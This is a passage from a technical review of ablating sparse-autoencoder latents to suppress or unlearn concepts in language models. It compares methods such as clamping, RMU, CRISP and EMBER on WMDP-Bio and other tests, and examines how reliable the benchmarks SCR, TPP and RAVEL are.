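| −10 to −15 | The probability of A starts to fall and that of C rises |
| −18 to −20 | C, with a probability above 0.99 |
| Far below −20 | Still C, but prediction error on ordinary text rises steeply from a very low level |

Clamping the latent to values as low as −30 did not affect the model's answers on unrelated subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university knowledge. Clamping a single latent therefore changed the answer with hardly any measured side effects, but only when it was clamped far below zero.

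The model's confidence in its wrong answer is odd, though, because a model that had lost the relevant knowledge should spread its probability over the four options, and this one was almost certain of C. Across the 24 orders of the options, it answered correctly five times, close to the six expected from guessing, but for other questions and latents the clamp changed between 2 and 24 of the answers. Farrell and colleagues point out that an edit might destroy knowledge, which should lead to guessing, or replace it with something else, which should lead to consistent errors.

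To remove more of the subject, they clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at once in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. They discarded latents active on more than 1% of tokens in Wikipedia text and, from the rest, took those most often active on hazardous biology text. They compared this method with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which finetunes the weights of three layers. RMU pushes activations on the unwanted text towards a fixed random direction while keeping activations on Wikipedia text the same. At similar WMDP-Bio scores, the SAE method lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but raised prediction error on web text less. RMU also biased the older model towards option A, which it chose for 62% of questions, compared with 25% before.

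Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the latents' directions mattered. Whenever a biology latent was active, they clamped a randomly chosen latent instead. On Gemma-2-2B this removed most of the unlearning effect, so the directions mattered in that model. On the older model, random directions worked about as well as the real ones. There, the SAE may have been useful mainly for detecting when to intervene, with any large disturbance being enough to spoil the answers.

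The study's results are evidence against the idea that an SAE is enough to remove knowledge cleanly. They don't show whether a difference-in-means direction, computed from biology and non-biology prompts, would have done better, because the study left that comparison to future work.

### Why zeroing can fail when clamping works

Zeroing a latent subtracts only the amount of the concept that the encoder detects. Suppose an activation has a component of 9 along the latent's decoder direction, and the encoder gives the latent a strength of 5. Zeroing the latent leaves a component of 4. Clamping it to −20 subtracts 25 and leaves −16, a value that ordinary text would almost never produce. Later layers that read along this direction then get a strong signal against the concept, which can outweigh other evidence for it.

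Evidence of a concept can remain after its latents are ablated for several reasons. Absorption and splitting leave parts of the concept in other latents. Some of it may also be in the reconstruction error, which editing latents cannot change, as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out. That error can be large. When Farrell and colleagues replaced activations in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B with SAE reconstructions, the prediction loss rose by 0.89. The model may also compute the concept again after the edit, from tokens on which the latent was inactive or from knowledge stored in later layers.

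In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) zeroed latents that respond to a single word. This lowered the model's logit for that word (its score before conversion to a probability) in 178 of the 208 combinations of SAE suite, model and layer tested, but often by very little. Among latents for ordinary nouns, only 13% changed the logit by more than 0.1 when zeroed. With Llama Scope SAEs, the word returned to within twice its earlier rank among the model's predictions 96 to 98% of the time. The model recovered less well when Gemma Scope latents were zeroed. Cho and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the SAEs were trained, since the choice of activation function did not explain it. When a zeroing experiment fails, the cause may therefore be the SAE as much as the model.

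A successful clamp shows that later layers use the direction, but the model may still hold all the relevant knowledge. A strong enough clamp would stop the model from using that knowledge even if none of it had been removed.

### What later SAE methods changed

Clamping a latent wherever it is active causes side effects when, say, a biology latent responds to a stray word in a history question. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, avoid this by judging the whole input before editing any of it. Their method, dynamic SAE guardrails, works as follows:

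1. Divide each latent's average squared strength on the unwanted text by its average on ordinary text. Among the latents with the highest ratios, choose 10 to 20 that are strongest on the unwanted text.
2. For a new input, compute the share of tokens on which at least one chosen latent is active.
3. If the share is higher than in about 95% of ordinary texts, clamp all the chosen latents to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise, change nothing.

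The experiment used the chat version of Gemma-2-2B and the same 522 questions, all of which the unedited model answers correctly. For each method, the table gives the settings that lowered the WMDP-Bio score most while keeping at least 99% of the MMLU score.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | Unrelated MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
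| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

Much of the improvement comes from checking the whole input. When Muhamed and colleagues used their own latents with ordinary clamping, strong clamps again lowered MMLU scores. Unlike a difference-in-means direction, the method doesn't need a contrast set. Muhamed and colleagues picked 20 latents by searching published descriptions for "Biology" and still beat RMU, although they had to try several thresholds to find a good one.

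The MMLU questions covered only history, geography, computer science and ageing. A guardrail that blocked all of biology, including what schoolchildren learn, would pass this test. The guardrail also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that traces of the knowledge may remain, and found that the guardrail gradually lost its effect when they finetuned the model on the blocked subject.

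*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's weights instead. It uses an SAE to find latents that are much more active on unwanted text than on related, harmless text. It then finetunes the model with LoRA to suppress these latents on the unwanted text, with extra loss terms that limit changes to other activations. The finished model runs without the SAE. The tests, unlike those in the guardrail experiments, include ordinary biology at high-school and college level.

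| Model | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | Fluency on biology prompts (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 1.24 |
| After RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 0.56 |
| After CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 1.07 |
| After RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 0.76 |
| After CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 0.92 |

CRISP kept more of the neighbouring knowledge than RMU on both models, which supports the argument that editing latents is more selective than shifting whole activations. Fluency still fell, and some latents responded to unrelated topics. Two that CRISP suppressed in Gemma were labelled as being about flowers and financial crises, but they were also active on text about viral replication and about poisoning and terrorism.

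The finetuning only has to keep the activations of the chosen latents low. It could do this by moving the information to directions that their encoders don't detect, and Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may persist in distributed form.

*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses latents to define a subspace that guides changes to the weights. Methods that use an SAE's directions without its encoder can alter the model's activations more on ordinary text than on the unwanted text. Suppose unwanted text has an activation of 2 along a latent's direction and ordinary text has −5. Projecting out the direction removes 5 units from the ordinary text and only 2 from the unwanted text, even though the latent is active only on the unwanted text because its encoder discards negative values. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language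 Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found this kind of mismatch in a diffusion language model, which writes by refining many tokens over repeated steps. At the early and middle stages of generation, the latents chosen for being more active on the unwanted text had directions along which ordinary text had the larger components.

### The French latent

A model's output is easier to separate from its knowledge when the concept being removed is a language. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, presented at ICML 2026, suppressed latents in Gemma 3 that respond to only one language, then tested whether the model could still write, understand and translate that language. Suppressing a single French latent stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU score intact. The paper concludes that such edits are shallow, because they change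 what the model tends to write and leave its knowledge in place.

The comprehension result matters more here than the MMLU score, which shows only that the edit did not damage general ability. MMLU is in English, so a model could lose all its French and still get the same score.

A model's output has to be in some language whatever the content, so one direction may have a lot of influence over which language it uses. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one latent at one layer switched the output language of Gemma models in up to 90% of cases. A direction can switch the output to French without containing any French vocabulary or grammar. The model's knowledge of French words is presumably stored in their embeddings and in the weights of many layers, none of which the ablation changes.

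Ablating the French latent stopped the model writing in French but kept its closely related ability to read French. The ablation is therefore clean if the target concept is "writing in French", but leaves most of the concept in place if the target is "French". The result doesn't favour SAEs over difference vectors, since Xie found the two about equally good at making a model answer in a given language. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* raises the possibility that other edits to activations, and even finetuning, are just as shallow.

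### Erasing concepts from token embeddings

Before the first layer, a model looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each token. Most methods for erasing concepts edit the MLPs but not the embeddings. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that this is one reason erased knowledge comes back, and built EMBER, a method that also edits the embeddings.

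EMBER starts with 300 sentences about a concept and 300 others. It takes all the tokens in them and approximates each token's embedding e as a sum of shared directions:

e ≈ y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + y_k z_k

Each direction z can contribute to at most 1% of the tokens, so it tends to represent something that a small group of tokens shares. EMBER picks the directions that contribute mainly to tokens found only in the concept sentences, has a language model check them, and subtracts their contributions. A strength setting lets it subtract more than the fitted amount.

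EMBER works much like an SAE, but it fits the strengths directly for each token instead of computing them with an encoder. Suslik and colleagues tested whether SAEs would do as well on eight concepts: gambling, COVID-19, baseball, ancient Rome, Harry Potter, Greek culture, golf and heroin. The scores below combine how well the concept was removed with how well other knowledge and coherent writing were preserved. Each pair of scores covers the concepts for which the SAE had suitable latents.

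| SAE | Concepts with latents | SAE score | EMBER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, earliest residual-stream SAE | 4 of 8 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Trained on Gemma-2-2B's embeddings | 8 of 8 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Trained on Llama-3.1-8B's embeddings | 7 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

The Gemma Scope SAE had no suitable latents for Harry Potter, Greek culture, golf or heroin. For Harry Potter, EMBER found a direction shared by names such as Hogwarts, Dumbledore and Hermione, while the SAE's closest latents were about magic and witchcraft. Google had trained that SAE on activations from running text, where such names appear in many contexts, rather than on embeddings.

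Training new SAEs on the embeddings solved most of the coverage problem but not the erasure problem. The SAE for Llama had three or four latents each for Harry Potter and baseball. Removing them at any strength did not change the model's accuracy on questions about those subjects. An SAE four times as wide had three to five times as many candidate latents, but it was no better at erasing the knowledge.

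On Gemma, the newly trained SAE erased much less than EMBER, although it changed nearly as many tokens (54 on average, compared with 60). The Gemma Scope SAE changed 223 and erased the least, so the number of edited tokens doesn't explain the SAEs' failure. Suslik and colleagues conclude that the SAE directions captured only part of what ties each token to the concept.

Subtracting more of a concept's direction from an embedding doesn't remove information stored in perpendicular directions. Suppose the embedding of "Hogwarts" is (3, 4), with a component of 3 along a direction for magic and 4 along a perpendicular direction shared by names from the books. Removing the magic component gives (0, 4), and subtracting twice as much gives (−3, 4). Both edits leave the component that identifies the books at 4. Editing more names the same way would leave that component in all of them.

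There are also reasons to expect an SAE to miss such directions in embeddings. It has only one training vector per token in the vocabulary, roughly 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama, whereas SAEs normally train on many millions of varied activations. SAEs also tend to miss rare concepts, so a direction shared by only a handful of names is likely to be missed. EMBER uses only tokens from the chosen sentences, half of which are about the concept, so the experimenter has already narrowed the search, as with a contrast set.

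The comparison is less direct than the scores make it look, because the two methods also used different rules to choose and remove their directions. It covers only embeddings, so an SAE in later layers, where CRISP works, might do better. EMBER also isn't a difference-in-means method. The experiment does show that a dictionary trained on exactly the vectors being edited can have latents for a concept, and that editing with them can still fail to remove it.

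EMBER may do more than remove a concept. Across a larger set of 18 concepts, it lowered Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concept from 84.4% to 45.8%. Replacing the same embeddings with the average embedding, which erases everything specific to those tokens, lowered accuracy only to 69.6%. EMBER removes less of each vector but has a larger effect, perhaps because it often subtracts more than the fitted amount. If so, it partly pushes the model away from the concept, as negative clamping does.

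### Recognising an answer the model no longer writes

Suslik and colleagues also asked each question in two formats. After CRISP, Llama's accuracy on open-ended questions about an erased concept fell from 67.1% to 4.8%. With four options to choose from, it was still right 36.9% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The gap was wider when they tuned CRISP to perform well on the open-ended test, with accuracy on eight of the concepts at 13.8% for open-ended questions and 61.0% for multiple choice. Someone who tested only with open-ended questions would conclude that most of the knowledge was gone.

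Accuracy also fell on closely related subjects. Suslik and colleagues asked, for example, about other fantasy novels after erasing Harry Potter. CRISP lowered accuracy on the open-ended versions of these questions from 79.3% to 43.4%. This looks much worse than CRISP's results on ordinary biology, but those came from erasing different concepts and used multiple-choice tests of whole school and college courses.

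RMU did better on multiple choice, lowering Llama's accuracy on the erased concepts to 22.8%, no better than guessing. But after brief finetuning on a few paragraphs about the concept, accuracy rose back to 70% with RMU and 76% with CRISP. Adding EMBER limited the recovery to 47% for RMU and 52% for CRISP, and a version that used matrix factorisation for both the embeddings and the MLPs reached only 35%. Recovery is good evidence that the knowledge had survived if the paragraphs don't contain the answers; otherwise the model may just have learned them again. Failure to recover is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, since more training or different text might bring it back.

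Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied the same problem in networks small enough to trace completely. Each network compressed 16 features into four dimensions and then reconstructed them, with features A and B stored in opposite directions along one axis. The researchers froze the encoder, so the information about B could not be lost, and trained the output for B to stay near zero. Afterwards, that output predicted whether B was present barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.505. Restoring the output's bias, a single number, raised the AUROC to 0.815.

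When they let the encoder change too, restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible predictors still found traces of B, so a silent output and a failed linear probe are not enough to show deletion. The surest test is to compare the edited model with one trained from scratch without the unwanted data, but that training is far too expensive for a large language model. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) proposes trying to restore the feature inside the edited model instead. Success would show that the knowledge survived, but failure might only mean that the method was wrong.

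The small networks also show what deletion can cost. Removing B's direction took A with it and raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.046, and LEACE did almost as much damage. Suppressing only the output for B left the error on A unchanged. If the two directions merely overlap, a linear edit can still separate them, but Samanta and colleagues proved that any such edit amplifies some activations by a factor of at least

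1 / √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the cosine between the directions. That is only 1.05 for a cosine of 0.3, but 3.2 for a cosine of 0.95, and no such edit exists when the directions are exactly opposite.

Precise suppression is enough for many purposes and may be preferable to deletion. A company might want an assistant that reads complaints in French but always replies in English, and deleting the model's French would leave it unable to read them. A researcher who ablates a latent to see how it affects the output doesn't need to delete the knowledge either. But someone who must remove personal data from a model before publishing its weights does need to delete it, and none of these experiments shows that ablating SAE latents can do that.

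## Benchmarks and repeated training runs: is the concept really isolated?

Even someone who only wants to suppress a concept needs to know that the chosen latents represent that concept and little else. In an early and influential test, Marks, Rager and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2025) ablated SAE latents so that a classifier stopped using gender to guess people's professions. Other researchers later turned this experiment into a standard score for SAEs.

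### SHIFT: ablating what a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues used short biographies labeled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every answer right by using profession, gender or a mixture of the two. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so gender did not predict profession. They trained one linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M and another on those of Gemma-2-2B. On the test set, the Gemma classifier's answers matched the person's gender 81.9% of the time and their profession 67.7% of the time.

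Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's answers, using SAEs for the attention, MLP and residual-stream activations of every layer, and keep the latents with the largest effects. This left 67 latents for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
2. Read the passages on which each of these latents is most active and decide whether it has anything to do with the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 and 43 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.
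3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies, using the ablated activations.

The table gives the percentage of test answers that agree with each label. For gender, 50 means that the classifier ignores it.

| Classifier | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
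| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Neurons ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 84.3 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 90.2 | 50.1 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

Retraining the classifier makes this a demanding test. Gender still predicts the label perfectly in the training biographies, so the new classifier would have relied on gender if it had remained easy to detect. Instead, the classifier's predictions stayed near 52% agreement with gender. A probe trained directly on gender labels might still have found more information about gender.

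The choice of latents mattered, since ablating random ones did nothing. Ablating neurons worked much worse than SHIFT, even though Marks and colleagues picked the neurons using the balanced data, which SHIFT never uses. But on Gemma, SHIFT also damaged information about profession, and accuracy rose from 76% to 95% only after retraining. The concept bottleneck, which classifies a text by its similarity to a list of concept vectors and needs no SAE, did better than SHIFT did before retraining.

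Marks and colleagues did not test a difference-in-means direction or LEACE, because both need examples that separate gender from profession. Someone who already suspects that the classifier relies on gender could write such examples fairly quickly. SHIFT is most useful to someone who doesn't know what the classifier relies on, because the list of latents can reveal it. Isolating gender in Gemma took 43 latents at many sites, so the result is little evidence of how well any single latent isolates a concept.

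### SCR, TPP and RAVEL

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, replaced the human judge in SHIFT with an automatic rule. Their score for spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a similarly biased classifier. They train a second classifier to predict the unwanted concept, find the n latents that influence it most, set those to zero, and compute

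SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

Each A is an accuracy on balanced data, and the oracle is a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 0 means ablation didn't help, and 1 means it removed all of the bias. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score (76.0 − 67.7) / (95.0 − 67.7) = 0.30 on Gemma. The benchmark uses four pairs of professions, where the unwanted concept is gender, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, where it is the reviewer's sentiment.

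Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) doesn't need two correlated labels. It uses one classifier for each class in a set, such as five professions, and ablates the latents that matter most to one of them:

TPP = (drop in the target classifier's accuracy) − (average drop in the others' accuracy)

The result is averaged over targets. If ablating the latents for dentists lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the other four by 2 points on average, the score for dentists is 0.23.

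Karvonen and colleagues chose zeroing over clamping for both scores because zeroing removes a concept only if the experimenter has found all the latents that represent it. But both scores come from classifiers applied to stored activations, and the model generates no text, so neither score measures damage to fluency or whether later layers rebuild the concept.

RAVEL does run the model. To make the model say that Paris is in Japan, the experimenter copies the values of some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A mask trained on 7,000 examples selects which latents to copy. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, the isolation score measures how often other facts stay the same, and the "disentangle" score is their average. A supervised method that learns directions from the labels scored 0.87, compared with about 0.71 for a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents.

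The RAVEL mask can include any number of latents, so a good score doesn't mean that a few latents hold the concept. For the country a city is in, Hoang and colleagues obtained masks with 2,828 latents in a TopK SAE and 12,900 in a ReLU SAE, each SAE having about 65,000 latents. Many of the selected latents were rarely active, but 1,167 in the TopK SAE and 7,715 in the ReLU SAE were active in at least eight of the contexts tested.

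### How reliable are the scores?

In May 2026, David Chanin published an audit of six of these tests, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The last column below gives the smallest gap between two SAEs, each tested once, that would be statistically significant at the 95% level. This gap is about 3.9 times the standard deviation across the five runs.

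| Score | Average | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Smallest convincing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| RAVEL, isolation | 0.736 | 2.5% | 0.07 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 39% | 0.04 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

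The SAE was the same in every run, so the 23% variation in TPP at 50 latents comes entirely from the test. Two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the average score to be told apart from a single run of each.

RAVEL's overall score is steady because changes in its two parts cancel out. The cause and isolation scores each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but their average had one of only 0.001, so isolation must have fallen by almost exactly as much as cause rose, and vice versa. Each new mask apparently struck a different balance between changing the country and leaving the other facts unchanged. In an ablation, these correspond to removing the concept and avoiding side effects, so the steady average is not a reliable guide to side effects. Chanin recommends the overall score and advises against using either part alone.

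To check whether repeatable scores also measure the right thing, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known directions, some nested within others. He then measured how closely each SAE's decoder directions matched the true ones. The table shows how well the SCR and TPP rankings of the SAEs agreed with the ranking by this measure, where +1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

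| Latents ablated | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 |

SCR with many latents gives higher scores to worse SAEs, probably because a good SAE needs few latents for the unwanted concept. If 500 latents are ablated and one holds the whole concept, the other 499 ablations can only do damage. Even with 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP looks better with more latents, but it tracked the SAEs' quality even more closely (+0.75 at 100 latents) when Chanin tested it on rare concepts that the SAEs had no room to represent. A score for isolating a concept shouldn't depend on concepts that are missing from the dictionary.

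Chanin also tested four SAEs repeatedly as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens of text. With 50 or more latents, both SCR and TPP tended to fall as training went on, in all four SAEs. With 10 latents, SCR fell in two of them. During the same runs, however, RAVEL's overall score rose, as did the accuracy of classifiers that read only a few latents. The falling scores could still mean that training makes SAEs worse at isolating concepts, perhaps by splitting a concept into more specific latents, but the synthetic data give an independent reason to distrust SCR and TPP.

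SCR and RAVEL can still detect a badly broken SAE. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent was active on the same tokens as before but had another latent's direction. SCR fell from 0.208 to −0.002, and RAVEL's overall score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The score for how well a latent's written description predicts its activity stayed at 0.790, so an accurate label doesn't show what an ablation will subtract.

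### What the audit changes

Several claims about better SAEs rest partly on these scores. In Chanin and colleagues' hedging study, SCR and TPP were highest with different weights for the nested levels of Matryoshka SAEs, and noise is now a plausible explanation. In the audit, Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds each, and a different SAE scored highest for each seed on SCR with 10 latents. The drop in SCR after Karvonen's short end-to-end finetune is also weak evidence that finetuning harms isolation.

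The evidence for a general advantage of Matryoshka SAEs is stronger. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs beat other designs by 30 to 40% on measures including SCR, mostly with 20 latents ablated. In the audit, a gap of about 12% exceeded the noise at that setting, and SCR with 20 latents still ranked the synthetic SAEs in roughly the right order. The advantage is probably real, but the scores don't measure its size reliably.

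The audit weakens the assumption that the SAE with the best SCR or TPP score has latents that isolate whatever concept someone wants to ablate. Both scores also cover only a few professions, product categories, genders and sentiments, so they can't show that the same SAE isolates French or a topic in biology. The audit doesn't invalidate SHIFT, because Marks and colleagues reported plain accuracies, compared them with those for random latents, and didn't use them to rank similar SAEs.

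### Training the SAE again

SAE training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same activations gives a partly different dictionary. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which such runs shared only about 30% of their latents. If a latent represents a concept the model itself uses, a similar latent should appear in most runs, and ablating it should have a similar effect.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors, and not on language models. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings and paired each latent with the one in another SAE whose direction fitted best. Let δ be the change in the encoder's output when Li ablated a latent, and δ' the change when Li ablated its partner. The error is

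ε = ‖δ' − δ‖² / ‖δ‖²

with both parts summed over the test images. An ablation carried over if ε was at most 0.25. For example, a partner whose effect has the right direction but half the size just passes.

| SAEs trained on | Pairs that passed | Latents that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 70% | 57% |

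No latent passed when Li paired it with one from an SAE whose decoder directions had stayed random, so even 12% is far above chance. But most ablations in the first two settings depended on the seed. Splitting doesn't seem to be the main cause, because replacing the partner with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE only raised the number of passes from 304 to 345 out of 2,560 pairs at layer 6.

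Similar directions were not enough either. At layer 6, both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine above 0.7 in 512 pairs, and 208 of those pairs failed. The reason is easier to see at the edited layer, before the later layers transform the change. There, the same kind of error equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' lists of strengths across all tokens, and r is the ratio of the overall sizes of those lists. If the directions agree well (c = 0.95) and the strengths are equally large (r = 1), but the latents are often active on different tokens (ρ = 0.7), the error is 0.67 and the pair fails. This simple calculation predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of pairs, so it would be a cheap first check for language models too.

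The units also depend on the SAE. Researchers call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be broken down further. Latents differ between seeds, which counts against uniqueness, and some rare concepts get no latent, which counts against completeness. Karvonen and colleagues cite work on "meta-SAEs", which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. These split single directions into several finer ones, so latents aren't necessarily the smallest units.

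An experimenter can still ablate a non-canonical latent successfully. However, "the French latent" then means a latent in one SAE, and a wider or retrained SAE may divide French differently. A difference-in-means direction has no training seed, so the same texts always give the same direction. But it depends on the choice of texts, so the equivalent of retraining the SAE is to recompute the direction from a new contrast set.

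### Does the chosen latent affect the output?

Experimenters usually find a latent for a concept by comparing the latent's activity on texts with and without that concept. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how well such comparisons predict the effect of an intervention. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that a statistical method ranked first for this task hardly changed that probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large.

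The model's own gradient predicts such effects much better. Let F be the model's log-probability for the answer, and let g_t be its gradient with respect to the activation at token t, which says how fast F changes as that activation moves. Zeroing a latent subtracts z_t d at each token, where z_t is the latent's strength and d its decoder direction, so the predicted change is

−(z₁ d·g₁ + z₂ d·g₂ + …)

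If the latent is active on one token with a strength of 5, and d·g is 0.02 there, ablating it should lower the log-probability by about 0.1. One backward pass gives this prediction for every latent in the SAE.

Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97% of cases, while a linear probe did so in 17 to 35%. The probe did worse than chance partly because it read only the last token. For roughly a third of the chosen latents in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it predicted little or no change, usually because the latent was never active at that token, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of exactly zero as wrong.

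The gradient reliably predicts the effect of an edit only when the edit is fairly small. When Guo and colleagues added a latent's direction at five times its highest observed strength, most predictions were off by more than half. The effects of the large negative clamps used in unlearning experiments therefore need to be tested directly. Choosing latents by their predicted effect also favours those that strongly affect the answer, and these may strongly affect the model's other outputs too.

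An ablation that has little effect is hard to interpret. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) reports that ablating individual latents had a negligible effect on whether models answered multiple-choice questions correctly, although a probe on the whole activation could predict correctness. The models may spread the information about correctness over many latents, or they may not use it.

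### Matched random latents

When an ablation has an effect, the next step is to check whether any similar edit would have had the same effect. Hoang and colleagues used a stronger control than ablating random directions, which removes almost nothing. For each set of latents they ablated in Gemma-2-2B, they also ablated 20 random sets with the same number of latents and similar activation frequency and strength.

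Their tasks tested whether the model could follow patterns in its prompt. In the "word content" task, for example, the prompt pairs trigger words with a label, such as "produce" and "smell" with "find". The model then has to give the right label when the trigger words appear among unrelated ones. Hoang and colleagues chose latents that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and zeroed them at the last token. They used only questions that the intact model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100% by construction. These are the results for the TopK SAE:

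| Task | Latents ablated | Accuracy after ablation | Accuracy with matched random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word from a repeated sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Word content | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying a made-up rule | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The gap between 18.4% and 93.6% is strong evidence that the nine latents matter for the task and that ablating any nine active latents wouldn't do the same damage. The effect was much smaller with a ReLU SAE, though, where ablating 25 latents chosen by the same rule lowered accuracy on word content only to 76.5%.

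Matched controls show that an effect is specific to the chosen latents, but not that those latents serve only one purpose. Hoang and colleagues report an overlap between the TopK sets for copying and word content which implies that the sets share four latents. Ablating the word content set therefore removes four of the five latents chosen for copying, and would presumably damage copying too. Confirming this requires testing copying after the ablation. Both tasks involve operations on the prompt, so the experiment would have to be repeated for a concept such as French or gender.

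### Checks for a careful ablation

Each of these experiments leaves out something that another one includes. Together they suggest what a report of a clean ablation should contain:

- The exact edit, including the layers, tokens, latents and any clamp value. If the experimenter clamped a latent below zero, the report should also give the result at zero.
- How the experimenter chose the latents, and results on texts that played no part in the choice.
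- Removal of the concept both in the model's output and in the activations, using a probe trained after the edit. A probe trained beforehand may fail only because the information has moved.
- Separate scores for removal, closely related concepts, general ability and fluency. An average can stay the same while one improves and another gets worse.
- Results for about 20 random sets of latents, matched in number, frequency and strength, with their spread as well as their average.
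- Results for a difference-in-means direction and for LEACE, computed from the same labelled texts that the experimenter used to find the latents.
- The same ablation with SAEs trained from at least two other seeds. Someone who relies on a public suite and can't retrain it can at least try another width or L0 at the same layer. For a difference-in-means direction, the counterpart is a new contrast set.
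- The variation between repeated runs of each test, so that readers can tell whether a difference between two methods is larger than the noise.
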